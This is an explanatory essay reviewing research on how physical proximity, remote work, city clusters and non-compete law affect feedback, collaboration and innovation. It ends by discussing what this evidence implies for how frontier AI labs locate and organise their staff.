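Researchers at MIT found something similar in the email of 2,834 of the university's professors and postdocs. They counted two people as having a weak tie if they wrote to each other but had no correspondent in common. When the campus closed on 23 March 2020, the daily number of weak ties fell by 6%, and the number of weak ties that had never appeared before fell by 39%. By July 2021 the estimated loss was about 5,000 ties, or nearly two per person.

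New weak ties clearly fell between people in different labs within 150 metres of each other, who would have been likely to meet by chance. The estimate for labs 150 to 650 metres apart was larger but very imprecise, so the study doesn't establish that the loss was mainly local. Inside labs, new email ties rose, presumably because people now wrote down what they used to say aloud. The study used weekend email to predict what weekdays would have looked like without the closure, which works only if the pandemic didn't change people's weekend habits.

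### Teaching junior colleagues

Tacit knowledge is hard to measure because people pass it on in conversation. Software engineers are a partial exception, since they review each other's code in writing. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2025) studies engineers at a large American online retailer, where at least one colleague must comment on a change before it goes live. The data cover 174,014 comments on the work of 1,055 engineers from August 2019 to December 2020.

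Before the pandemic, about half the engineers on the main campus were on teams that sat together in one building. Another third were on teams split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Whether an engineer's team sat together sometimes depended on whether there was a free desk near the others. After the offices closed, everyone worked from home. If sitting together increases feedback, engineers on the one-building teams should have received more of it than those on split teams before the closure, and lost that advantage afterwards.

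While the offices were open, engineers on one-building teams received 23.9% more comments per program than engineers on two-building teams. After the offices closed, the gap was 7.1%. Following the same engineers over time, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that losing proximity cut feedback by 18.3%. Helpful and well-explained comments fell slightly more than comments in general, so the engineers lost useful feedback as well as nitpicking. The entire difference came from teammates. Feedback from engineers on other teams, who supplied about half the comments, changed by similar amounts in both groups, which makes it unlikely that one-building teams had received more comments simply because their projects needed more checking.

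Teams split between the two buildings, a ten-minute walk apart, exchanged no more feedback than teams scattered across several states. Lin and colleagues counted a team as onsite if its members were in the same city, so their onsite group probably includes many teams that had already lost much of the benefit of being close.

Engineers in the same building also exchanged 14.5% less feedback if even one member of their team sat in another building. Emanuel and colleagues think meetings are part of the reason. Teams split between buildings held their daily meeting online for everybody, because ten to fifteen minutes hardly justified a ten-minute walk. In 16 teams, a new hire split a team that had been in one building, and feedback among the existing members fell by 1.71 comments per program compared with teams whose new hire didn't cause a split. That is a large drop from an average of 6.5,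 but with so few teams it is only weakly significant.

Newcomers and younger engineers lost the most feedback, as one would expect if the comments were a form of training. Women lost 3.71 comments per program when their team stopped sitting together, compared with 1.01 for men. Women also asked fewer people for reviews once they were remote, while men asked about as many as before.

This teaching reduced senior engineers' own output. Before the closure, a senior engineer whose team shared one building completed 0.76 fewer programs a month than one whose team was split between two. Engineers at the firm typically wrote two a month in the main code-base. The difference disappeared when the offices closed. One senior engineer called the results "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

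Emanuel and colleagues could check these results when the firm reopened. The firm first asked engineers to come in two days a week. They averaged 0.6 days, and neither the quality nor the quantity of their code changed noticeably. Under a later three-day rule, they averaged 1.9 days. Compared with engineers on scattered teams, those whose whole team was on the main campus then became 2.2 percentage points less likely to add files that someone later deleted (which happened in about 15% of programs) and 1.4 points less likely to introduce a bug that forced the team to undo the change. They also wrote 11.7% fewer programs. The better code came from less experienced engineers and the lower output from more experienced ones.

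The reopening is weaker evidence than the closure, because the scattered teams now included people who lived far away and differed in other ways from the rest. The estimate for bugs also becomes imprecise with the full set of controls. Still, the same pattern appeared when teams lost proximity and when they regained it.

The benefit seems to last after teammates stop sitting together. In 2021, when everyone was still remote, engineers who had sat with their teams before the closure wrote code with fewer bugs and fewer discarded files, and the others took years to catch up. The firm kept no quality records before December 2020, so these engineers may have been better from the start, but the gap was widest for those who had spent the most months on a team located in one building. An earlier version of the paper, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), reports that proximity held back pay rises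 at first but increased them in the long run.

The retailer also changed whom it hired. People under 29 made up more than half of new engineers while the offices were open and less than a third while they were closed. A firm that can't easily train beginners can hire people trained elsewhere, but this can't continue indefinitely if every firm does it.

### Meeting new collaborators

Managers decide who works together in a company, but university scientists mostly find their own collaborators, so moving to another corridor can change whom they work with.

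*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) compares pairs of labs before and after they became neighbours on the Jussieu campus in Paris, home of a large science university. The campus moved its labs in five waves between 1997 and 2014 while workers removed asbestos, which the French government had banned from public buildings in 1996. Labs often had to leave at short notice and had little say in where they went.

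Labs that ended up in the same building became 3.5 times as likely to publish together in a given year. The baseline was very low, at 0.4% of lab pairs per year, and the increase took at least two years to appear. It came mostly from labs whose earlier research had little in common. Labs in similar fields gained less, probably because they already knew of each other from conferences and journals.

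These moves had a drawback for the campus as a whole. The labs had new neighbours, but they worked less with labs farther away, and the share of their work that crossed lab boundaries fell. Catalini thinks the emergency seating plan was worse than the one the labs would have chosen themselves.

The moves also separated 248 pairs of neighbouring labs. Catalini found no significant drop in their joint work and concludes that proximity matters mainly for finding partners. Matt Clancy draws the same lesson for cities in his newsletter What's New Under the Sun, arguing that people need to be close to start a relationship but much less so to keep it going.

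The evidence for the second half of that claim is thin. One of Catalini's estimates implies that separated labs wrote about a third fewer joint papers and two others imply a small increase, but none is statistically significant. Separation did reduce collaboration among labs with similar research interests, though that result is only weakly significant. The separated labs were also still on one campus, no more than about 450 metres apart, so we can learn little from them about established partners on different continents.

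Labs gradually cited more of the same literature after becoming neighbours and less after being separated, even if they kept collaborating. When newly neighbouring labs published together, they were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the top quarter by citations. After labs were separated, their joint papers became less likely to reach the top quarter.

A much shorter encounter can also start a collaboration. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment run with Harvard Medical School during a grant competition for medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events, and the organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, half the people in each room stood by posters of their ideas while the other half walked around,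 and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, so people had the same written information about participants in other rooms as about those in their own.

Sharing a room for an hour and a half raised the chance that two people would apply for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%, an increase of 75% (confidence interval 4% to 112%). Roughly 6,500 pairs shared a room, so they submitted about 18 joint applications, compared with the ten expected if they had not. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the effect was about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital.

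The effect was strongest for people in the same clinical area, whereas Catalini found that proximity helped most when labs had little in common. The time available may explain the difference. An applicant with four weeks until the deadline needs a partner whose work she already understands, while neighbours who meet for years can discover less obvious reasons to work together. Shared background also seems to help a project survive. *Engineering serendipity*, which covers 15,817 pairs of scientists, reports that people who had applied for a grant together were more likely to later publish together if they came from the same field.

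### Routine work and staff turnover

For established employees doing familiar work, working from home a couple of days a week seems to do little harm. The best evidence is a randomised trial at Trip.com, a travel company based in Shanghai, reported in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024; Liang is affiliated with the company). The trial covered 1,612 engineers, marketers and finance staff for six months from August 2021. Those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, and the rest came in every day.

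Over the six months, 4.8% of the hybrid group quit, compared with 7.2% of the others. The hybrid group's performance reviews were no worse over the next two years. On a five-grade scale, the largest gap in any half-year was less than 0.06 of a grade. Innovation scores, which reviewers recorded separately for jobs that involved it, did not differ either. Among the 653 programmers, Bloom and colleagues could rule out a change of 10% or more in lines of code written. Promotion rates were also similar, although the data were too noisy to exclude a gap of two percentage points in every period. Trip.com extended the policy to the whole company.

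The trial tested a mild change, as many employees used only one of their two remote days, usually Friday. The company also excluded interns and new recruits on probation, reasoning that they especially needed to learn on site. The remaining staff had been there for 6.4 years on average, compared with 1.4 years for the engineers at the American retailer. Emanuel and colleagues' results would predict little harm to such a group, so the two studies don't conflict.

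The trial could also easily have missed harm that spread within teams. Trip.com assigned individuals by birthday, so members of the same team fell into both groups. If one absent colleague reduces the feedback that everyone else exchanges, the employees who came in every day would have suffered too, and comparing them with the hybrid group would hide the harm. Randomising whole teams would avoid this. Lines of code are also a poor measure of teaching, since experienced engineers at the retailer wrote more code when they worked apart, while beginners' code got worse.

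### Visits, days at home and offices in other cities

Distance hurts work most when people don't yet know what to ask or whom to ask. A junior engineer, for example, can't ask for help with a mistake she hasn't noticed. At the retailer, engineers who sat with their teams asked 48% more follow-up questions about the comments they received, and the difference disappeared when the offices closed. Choosing between finished ideas or writing code for a familiar system involves less of this uncertainty and seems to suffer less from distance.

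Visits should then help most with starting collaborations. The Harvard experiment suggests that even one evening can be enough, and cheaper travel has helped scientists work together over longer distances. Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and Patrick Gaulé studied how falling travel costs affected chemists. Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018) reports that scientists took on more novel and higher-quality projects, and more projects that combined different skills or needed specialised equipment. Strong scientists in weak local environments benefited most.

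Teaching probably needs more than occasional visits. At the retailer, code quality improved only under the three-day rule. The number of days matters less than whether people come in on the same ones. On a typical day under the two-day rule, engineers on teams based at one site shared the office with fewer than 10% of their teammates. This rose to 27% under the three-day rule, when 58% of these teams had at least one day a month with everybody present. Trip.com avoided mismatched days by fixing the home days, so everyone was in on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. None of these experiments tested having a distant team gather for one full week each quarter, which would average under half a day a week but with complete overlap.

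Part-time presence also restored some of the weak ties at MIT. When the campus reopened in the autumn of 2021, with many labs limited to three days a week, a larger share of new ties than predicted were between people in nearby labs. The total number of new ties did not exceed the prediction, so the recovery was incomplete.

Working from home differs from working in another city. An employee who stays home on Fridays can come in when an experiment goes wrong, and she still sees her colleagues on other days. An employee in another city would need a flight to do either. The extra distance seems to matter little for daily code review, because most of the loss already occurs when colleagues are a ten-minute walk apart, but it matters a lot for anything that depends on coming in at short notice or sharing working hours.

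Someone in a distant office usually has colleagues there. Ten engineers in London can teach one another and meet people from neighbouring teams at lunch, but they lose contact with the other office. Someone who works alone from home in another city loses both kinds of contact. A single distant member can weaken feedback within the rest of a team, so a company with two offices would probably do better to keep each team together in one office and use visits to maintain ties between the two.

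## Why research gathers in a few cities

The benefits of sitting together don't explain why so many AI companies pay San Francisco rents, because a company can seat a team in one building in any city. Economists usually explain clusters by agglomeration effects, the gains in productivity that firms and workers get from being in a larger cluster. Alfred Marshall described the main ones in 1890. It has been hard to show that these effects exist, because people in a large cluster may be more productive only because productive people choose to live there.

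### How a cluster could make people more productive

One reason research gathers in a few cities is what economists call a shared labour market. An engineer who specialises in keeping long training runs going when hardware fails may refuse to move to a city with only one AI lab, because she would depend entirely on that lab. In a city with ten, she can find another job within weeks if hers goes badly. Employers also gain, since they can fill a specialised post quickly and choose among several candidates.

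Clusters also support specialised suppliers, who need many customers nearby to stay in business. A start-up in the Bay Area, for example, can hire a lawyer who has drafted hundreds of financing deals. Investors, who supply capital, also work better when they can visit the companies they fund. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) found that when new airline routes cut the travel time between venture capitalists and companies they had already invested in, those companies innovated more and were more likely to go public or be acquired.

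Marshall's best-known idea is the knowledge spillover, in which useful knowledge passes from one organisation to another without payment. He wrote that in an industrial district the secrets of a trade are "in the air". An engineer might hear over dinner that a rival has abandoned an approach her own team was about to try, and save her team two months.

These benefits grow with the cluster, which attracts more firms until high rents and wages start to drive some away. But selection could also produce this concentration, since inventors whose careers are taking off may move to the Bay Area because companies there make them the best offers. A strong university or a local subsidy could also attract inventors to a city and help them patent. In either case, people in big clusters would patent more than people elsewhere even if they gained nothing from working near one another.

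### Moretti's study and Wiebe's correction

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) is the most influential attempt to separate the effect of clusters on productivity from the tendency of productive inventors to move to them. Moretti followed 109,846 American inventors through their patents. The ten largest clusters held 69% of inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology. Inventors patented more when their city had more inventors in the same field, with an elasticity of 0.0676, so doubling the size of a cluster goes with about 5% more patents per inventor. Moretti concluded that moving to a large cluster makes an inventor more productive.

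Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, used this result as its main evidence on technology clusters when funding work on housing policy, and hired the economist Michael Wiebe to extend it. He found ten problems. Wiebe (2026) describes the two most serious in a comment in the July 2026 issue of the American Economic Review, which also published the original article.

The basic correlation can't rule out selection, so Moretti ran an event study comparing inventors' patenting before and after they moved city. If large clusters help, inventors should patent more after moving to a larger cluster and less after moving to a smaller one. If rising inventors tend to move to large clusters, their patenting should already be increasing before they move. Moretti's regression didn't compare patenting before and after in this way, because it didn't isolate the change in cluster size that came from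 moving. Wiebe calculated the difference in size between each mover's old and new clusters, tested whether patenting changed in proportion, and found no effect.

Moretti also guarded against influences such as a local subsidy for biotechnology by using an instrument, a variable that should affect cluster size without affecting patents in any other way. His instrument was the change in the number of inventors that firms employed in other cities. A company that is expanding its research across the country will probably expand its Boston lab too, for reasons unrelated to Boston.

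Moretti's code measured each change by subtracting the previous row of data from the current one. The rows weren't sorted by city, so the code sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's. When Wiebe calculated the changes within each city, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

Wiebe points out that his event study could have missed a real effect of cluster size if the data record moves that never happened, and there are signs that they do. According to his appendix, the patent database assigns Fremont, California, to three different economic areas, so an inventor who stayed in Fremont could appear to move. Moretti's code also removed suffixes from names, which turned Paul H. Hamisch Jr. and Sr. into one inventor.

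The July issue lists no reply from Moretti. Wiebe writes in *Moretti replication published in AER* that Moretti never answered his July 2023 email about the event study, but later refereed the comment for the journal and gave useful feedback.

The remaining correlation between cluster size and patenting may or may not be causal. In Wiebe's rebuilt sample the elasticity is 0.0588, so a doubling of cluster size is associated with about 4% more patents. That estimate covers only the most prolific tenth of inventors. Among the other 90%, those in larger clusters patent slightly less. Moretti defined the top tenth by lifetime patents, so it is more likely to include inventors who did well after moving to a large cluster than those who did poorly there. This selection alone could create some of the correlation.

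Moretti also reported that inventors in larger clusters produce better patents, judged by citations. That result came mostly from how his code handled uncited patents. After correcting the code, Wiebe found about 5% fewer citations per patent for each doubling of cluster size. He suggests that firms in big clusters may file more weak patents to use in lawsuits. Weighting patents by citations makes the correlation between cluster size and inventors' output smaller but still positive.

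Another correction makes the correlation more relevant to San Francisco. Moretti reported that it was about equally strong in small and large clusters, but his regression omitted a necessary term. With the term included, the elasticity is 0.14 in the largest quarter of clusters and 0.02 in the smallest. If the link is causal, the biggest clusters matter far more than Moretti thought. If it isn't, the best inventors and firms may be especially likely to locate in the biggest clusters.

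### Colleagues or neighbours

Moretti's cluster includes an inventor's own colleagues as well as people at other firms. Jin, Kermani and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation Spillovers Within Firms and Within Cities*, separated the two groups. They matched patents to the employment histories of more than 500,000 inventors, so they could see job changes even in years when an inventor patented nothing. This should avoid many of the false moves that worried Wiebe, although they could match only a third of all inventors.

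One study found that a 10% increase in the number of inventors at a person's firm is associated with a 2.2% increase in that person's citation-weighted patents. A second estimate, based on changes in the number of inventors graduating from the university programmes where each firm usually recruits, implies a gain of about 5%.

Before controlling for who the inventors were, Jin and colleagues found that a 10% increase in the number of inventors at other firms in the city was associated with about 3% more output per inventor. This fell to about 1% when they compared each inventor only with herself over time. When they also compared each firm only with itself, the figure was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that cities look productive largely because productive people and firms choose them.

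That last control may remove too much. If a large cluster makes it easier to start a good company, some of the company's quality is a benefit of the cluster, but Jin and colleagues' regression would count it as sorting.

*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) does find spillovers between firms, using state income taxes to predict where top inventors would move. When New Jersey raises taxes on high earners, some of its top inventors leave, and places such as Santa Clara receive more of them for reasons unrelated to research there. One additional top inventor raised local patenting by 6%, and by 4% among inventors who had never patented with the newcomer and worked for a different employer. These figures are for total patents by local inventors, so some of the increase may come from more people patenting rather than more patents per person.

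The 6% rise in patenting for each top inventor gained can't apply to the biggest clusters. The average area in the data gained fewer than 0.4 top inventors a year, while the busiest gained 81 in a single year. If each of those 81 had raised patenting by 6%, it would have grown more than a hundredfold there. The figure probably describes places where top inventors rarely arrive.

Evidence from new research sites fits this interpretation. *The Geographic Expansion of Innovative Firms* (Chikis, Kleinman and Prato, NBER, 2026) looks at what happens when a company starts doing research in a new area. Ten years later, local inventors outside the company were citing its patents about 25% more, and other local firms in the same technology had become about 10% more efficient at patenting. Citations had shown no upward trend before the company arrived, so it's unlikely that companies were choosing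 places that had already begun to cite them. Spillovers grew with the size of the site, but less than proportionally.

So a city's first research lab may help it a lot, while one more lab in San Francisco may do little for its neighbours. The evidence is too mixed to be confident of this, and the stronger correlation Wiebe found in large clusters suggests the opposite.

### Tracing knowledge from firm to firm

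Measuring output detects spillovers indirectly. Tracking the knowledge itself would be better, but Paul Krugman complained in 1991 that knowledge flows "leave no paper trail" (quoted in the UCLA Anderson Review).

Patents leave a record of how knowledge spreads, since each patent cites earlier ones. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, checked whether those citations tend to come from nearby. A chip patent from San Jose will attract many citations from San Jose simply because so many chip engineers work there. To account for this, they matched each patent that cited an earlier one with a comparison patent of about the same date and in the same technology class that didn't cite it. The citing patents were more likely than the comparison patents to come from the same metropolitan area as the earlier patent.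 This tendency faded very slowly over time.

The result depends on how well the comparison patents are matched. A broad technology class may mix several specialities that are each based in different cities. A San Jose patent on memory chips would then appear to have local spillovers because the comparison patents came from other specialities. Thompson and Fox-Kean made this objection in 2005 in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*. When they matched patents by narrower categories, they found that inventors still favoured citing patents from their own country, but not from their own state or metropolitan area. Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg defended the original result in the same journal.

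Later researchers have mostly found local effects. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, studied American patents from 1976 to 2015 and found that citations became more local even as communication became much cheaper. *Localized Knowledge Spillovers* uses clusters drawn around research labs instead of states and metropolitan areas, and again links clustering to local citations.

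A citation still doesn't show how the knowledge travelled. In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) used location data from about 425,000 smartphones in Silicon Valley to see when workers from different firms were in the same place. They then checked whether firms whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more.

Firms may arrange meetings with companies they already want to learn from, so a simple comparison would confuse cause and effect. Atkin and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at neighbouring firms in unrelated industries. For example, a chip designer might be next door to an accountancy firm, and a software company next door to a dental supplier. If the accountants and the dental suppliers often end up in the same places, it is probably because of the roads, cafés and commuting routes that the chip designer and the software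 company also use. Meetings predicted from the neighbours' movements led to substantially more citations.

This is the best evidence that chance contact between rival firms spreads knowledge within a city. Cities may still add little to inventors' output. Catalini found that labs which became neighbours on the Jussieu campus gradually drew on more of the same literature. People in a cluster may likewise build more on one another's ideas and less on distant ones, without producing more in total.

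Knowledge can also travel between cities inside a company. Giroud, Liu and Mueller, in *Innovation Spillovers Across U.S. Tech Clusters*, report that when a cluster grows, inventors in other cities become more productive if their employer also has a site in that cluster, regardless of distance. A company could therefore get some of the benefit of San Francisco by keeping an office there and doing much of its research elsewhere. But an earlier version of the paper cited Moretti to rule out selection, so the link between cluster size and local productivity needs checking again.

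### Why California's law on non-competes matters

If people learn mostly from colleagues, their knowledge reaches other firms mainly when they change jobs. Non-compete clauses in employment contracts can prevent this by barring people from joining or starting a rival for a set period after they leave, often a year. California has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872, so an engineer in San Francisco can resign on Friday and start at a competitor on Monday. She may not take documents or disclose trade secrets, but she keeps her sense of which ideas are worth trying.

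The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that Silicon Valley overtook the computer industry around Boston partly because California courts, unlike those in Massachusetts, did not enforce non-compete agreements. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). They found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, so the cause is more likely to be statewide, such as the law, than a local habit. But people in other industries, who are protected by the same law, didn't change jobs more often in California than elsewhere, so the law may matter only where people have a strong reason to move.

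Michigan provides a cleaner test. The state banned non-competes until 1985, when legislators repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while rewriting a broader statute. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming compared Michigan's inventors with those in states that still refused to enforce the clauses. Job changes among Michigan's inventors fell by about 8% relative to inventors in those states, and by more among specialists in narrow fields. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. In *Locked In?* (2022), Balasubramanian and colleagues found that workers there changed jobs about 11% more often after the ban and that pay for new hires rose by about 4%.

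These results show that non-compete law affects how often people change employers, but not that a cluster needs a ban on non-competes. Chinese companies can enforce non-competes for up to two years if they pay the former employee, and English courts enforce those they consider reasonable, yet frontier labs have developed in Beijing, Hangzhou and London.

### From a shared building to a shared city

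Emanuel and colleagues found that a ten-minute walk was enough to remove most of the extra feedback they measured, so OpenAI's engineers can't get this benefit from having Anthropic across town. A lab could get all of it by putting its whole staff in one building in Denver, where rents are lower. Rival labs must share a city for some other reason, which may not involve higher productivity.

One possible reason is that people often start companies after leaving an established one, and they tend to start them where they already live. Steven Klepper, in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (2010), argued that Detroit's car industry and Silicon Valley's chip industry both grew largely because employees of a few successful firms left to found others nearby. Anthropic's founders likewise left OpenAI and stayed in San Francisco. Jin and colleagues found that doubling the number of inventors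 at a firm raises an inventor's chance of founding a company within five years by about a tenth, from a base of 0.5%. A city with one large and successful lab would then get more labs, even if the labs learned nothing from one another.

Capital may also keep labs together. Bay Area investors know the local founders and can visit them easily, so a new lab may raise money faster there. But investors will also fund good companies elsewhere. DeepMind took early money from Founders Fund, a San Francisco venture capital firm, and stayed in London. Frontier labs now raise billions from cloud companies and sovereign wealth funds, which can easily send people to visit a distant lab, so local capital probably matters more when a lab is starting out than later.

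Finally, experienced staff may refuse to move. A researcher in San Francisco may have a partner with a job there, children in school and a visa that makes changing jobs complicated. A new lab that needs fifty such people will find it easier to open where they live. Even if they would all be just as productive in Chicago, the first lab to move there would have to persuade its staff to leave a city with many employers for a city with one. Labs could therefore stay in San Francisco long after the original reason for choosing it had gone.

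## How far this evidence applies to frontier AI labs

Rival labs may share San Francisco for reasons that have little to do with productivity, but each lab still has to decide whether to spread its researchers across several cities. The evidence from papers and patents seems to favor keeping them together. Lin, Frey and Wu found that papers by distant teams are slightly less likely to be disruptive, by about one percentage point after all their controls. That suggests a lab split between San Francisco and London will make fewer breakthroughs, but only if lab work resembles the work in the data and citations show which AI results mattered.

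### Scaling up with large teams

Much of the progress at frontier labs has come from making a known design larger and training it better. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists the sizes of OpenAI's early language models as 0.12 billion weights for GPT-1, 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and about 175 billion for GPT-3. The architecture hardly changed. Researchers who build on GPT-3 have good reason to cite the earlier models too, and those citations lower GPT-3's disruption score, even though few papers of its time changed the field more.

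Frontier models also take many people to build. Google's first Gemini report, in 2023, has more than a thousand authors, while the remote teams that Lin, Frey and Wu studied averaged about five people by the end of the study period. Some researchers think that size alone makes a team less disruptive. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), the preprint of a 2019 *Nature* article, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. As teams grew from one member to 50, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the 5% most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive. About two thirds of the effect remained when the analysis compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for topic.

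If that holds for AI, a lab's size matters far more than its geography, and moving a thousand people into one city would do little to make their joint work disruptive. But the result is weakest in the fields closest to AI. The only consistent exceptions Wu, Wang and Evans found were in fields such as computing and engineering, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, which the study's journal-only database did not cover. They also studied software directly, using projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and counting a copy of a project as a citation. However, 69% of the projects had the highest possible disruption score, so the index was of little use for comparing most of them.

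The effect of team size is also disputed elsewhere. On Huang and Xie's alternative score, average disruption rises with team size, from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, but the score is flawed because it rates nearly every famous paper as disruptive. Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, argue that how well a team's members complement each other explains 75–85% of the link between team size and disruption. Their measure of synergy can't support this because it is team size in another form. They calculate it for each field from how common each team size is, so two teams of six in the same field always get the same score, however well they work together.

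A lab could try to keep the benefits of small teams by giving a few people their own project. But Wu, Wang and Evans found that among papers funded by large government agencies between 2008 and 2012, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. They suggest that funders may prefer safe proposals, or that teams must deliver what they promised. A small team whose work has to fit into the next training run is under similar pressure.

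Most of a frontier lab's work builds on existing ideas, which is what the company wants. A method that cuts training costs by a tenth is valuable even if it adds to earlier methods instead of replacing them. The bibliometric studies give little reason to expect distance to harm such work, since citations rise with the distance between co-authors. The more relevant warning is that software engineers at the American retailer got less feedback on their code when they stopped sitting together. Training a model involves a lot of code, and an unnoticed bug can waste weeks of computing.

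### What the disruption index shows about AI

For the remote penalty to matter to a lab's more original work, the index should at least identify the AI papers that proved important. Huang and Xie tested it on 276 papers that had won Test of Time awards, which computer science conferences give to older papers with lasting influence. In random pairs of an award-winning and an ordinary paper, the index ranked the winner higher only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. It did better on papers behind the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, at 79%, but there were only 38 of those.

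Lin, Yang and Wu defend the index by pointing out that great papers can be either strongly developing or strongly disruptive. When they ignored the sign of the score and used only its size, the index's success rate at identifying Nobel Prize papers rose from 78% to 89%. They did not run this check on Test of Time papers, but the same may be true of them. If so, many of the best computer science papers are developing ones, and a lab that became slightly less disruptive might lose none of its best work.

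Studies disagree about whether AI research has become more or less disruptive. According to the inventory by Wu, Wu and colleagues, Tang and colleagues (2024) scored 646,100 AI papers and found that average disruptiveness fell from 1950 to 2014, then rose sharply as deep learning became dominant. Liang and colleagues found that papers from AI conferences became much more disruptive after 2010. But Cao and Cai (2026), also in the inventory, found that AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades in almost every branch of the field. A separate paper listed under Tang and colleagues judged 665,000 AI researchers' papers by content instead of citations and found that disruptiveness declined between 1961 and 2023.

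The rise in citation scores after 2010 is plausible. Deep learning made many older methods obsolete, so authors stopped citing them. Many newcomers were also entering the field, and someone who learned about neural networks in 2016 may never have read the older work. Both changes would raise the index even if new ideas were no more original than in earlier decades. The latest papers Tang and colleagues studied, from 2019, had also had little time to gather citations.

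Short citation histories are a bigger problem for *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, a student project by Lau and Lau at the University of Hong Kong. They scored 16,202 papers from four leading AI conferences and found that average disruption fell in 2021 and rose in 2023 and 2024. The rise may not last, because papers from 2024 had collected only about two years of citations when the students finished. It also may not apply to language models, because nearly 60% of the sample came from a single computer vision conference.

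These trends show that a field's disruption scores can change a great deal within a few years when its dominant method changes. Distance, which the trends don't measure, changes the scores very little. An AI lab that notices fewer breakthroughs after opening a second office should therefore first check whether the whole field has slowed.

Comparisons between companies and universities are no clearer. Liang and colleagues found that industry papers had an average disruption score 42% higher than academic papers, although academic papers combined sources in more unusual ways. Average disruption scores are usually close to zero, so a large percentage difference can be a tiny absolute one. Chow and Poon, two Hong Kong students, found the opposite in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, which examined 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021. After adjustment, 10.3% of purely academic papers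 were in the most disruptive tenth for their year, compared with 7.8% of industry papers. The industry papers were about twice as likely to be among the most cited tenth.

Liang and colleagues used papers from AI conferences, while Chow and Poon included anything that their database labelled as AI. An academic paper that applies a standard neural network to crop disease can score highly if the few papers that cite it cite none of its references. Such papers could account for much of the academic lead.

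Following individual researchers over time should remove some of these differences. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that researchers who moved from universities to industry then produced less novel work with less impact. According to the inventory, which cites data on 143,000 researchers, their work also became less disruptive. Companies may direct researchers towards products. They may also let researchers publish only their minor results, so a scientist's published work could get worse even as her actual work improved.

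### Results that never reach the data

Most AI researchers in the United States work in industry, where publishing is optional. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a Becker Friedman Institute summary of a study of 42,000 AI researchers linked to American employment records, puts the share in industry at 68% in 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Researchers who moved permanently from academia to industry published 65% fewer papers a year on average and obtained 530% more patents. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) estimate in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* that moves to top technology companies reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,000 a year.

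The papers that frontier labs don't publish are probably among the most important. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture and training method, citing competition and safety. In September 2024 it released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining the training method. Four months later DeepSeek published a method for training a similar model, and papers that cite the method now cite DeepSeek. A citation database would therefore credit the discovery to Hangzhou, although OpenAI had made it earlier in San Francisco.

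Secrecy could bias the comparison between onsite and remote teams in either direction. Universities publish most of their work, and academics often collaborate over long distances. If secretive labs mostly keep their teams in one city, publication data omit their best onsite work and understate the advantage of working in the same place. But labs split between two cities also keep their best remote work secret, which would bias the comparison the other way. Patents fill only part of the gap, since a company can protect a training method more cheaply by keeping it secret.

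The labs could study this themselves, because they have records of code reviews, experiments and messages, and staff who move between offices. A lab could compare how much feedback engineers received before and after a team split, as Emanuel and colleagues did at the retailer, and count how many of each team's proposed experiments went into the final model. Outsiders can't make either comparison because they can't see these records, including which experiments failed.

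### Labs with several offices

Some of the strongest labs already work in more than one city. Google merged its California-based Brain team with London's DeepMind in 2023, and the Gemini models that followed have had technical leads in both places, whose time zones are eight hours apart. DeepSeek recruits researchers in Hangzhou and Beijing, which are far apart but in the same time zone.

Attendance rules vary too. Anthropic's job advertisements in 2025 asked staff to be in an office at least 25% of the time, or a little over one day a week, while OpenAI's usually specified three days. Google's general rule was also three days, but in February 2025 its co-founder Sergey Brin urged staff working on Gemini to come in every weekday. He wanted them to move faster because he thought the race to build human-level AI had entered its last stage. He offered no evidence that attendance improves research.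 At the retailer, only a three-day rule helped. Anthropic required less than that, but its rule was a minimum, and many employees presumably came in more often.

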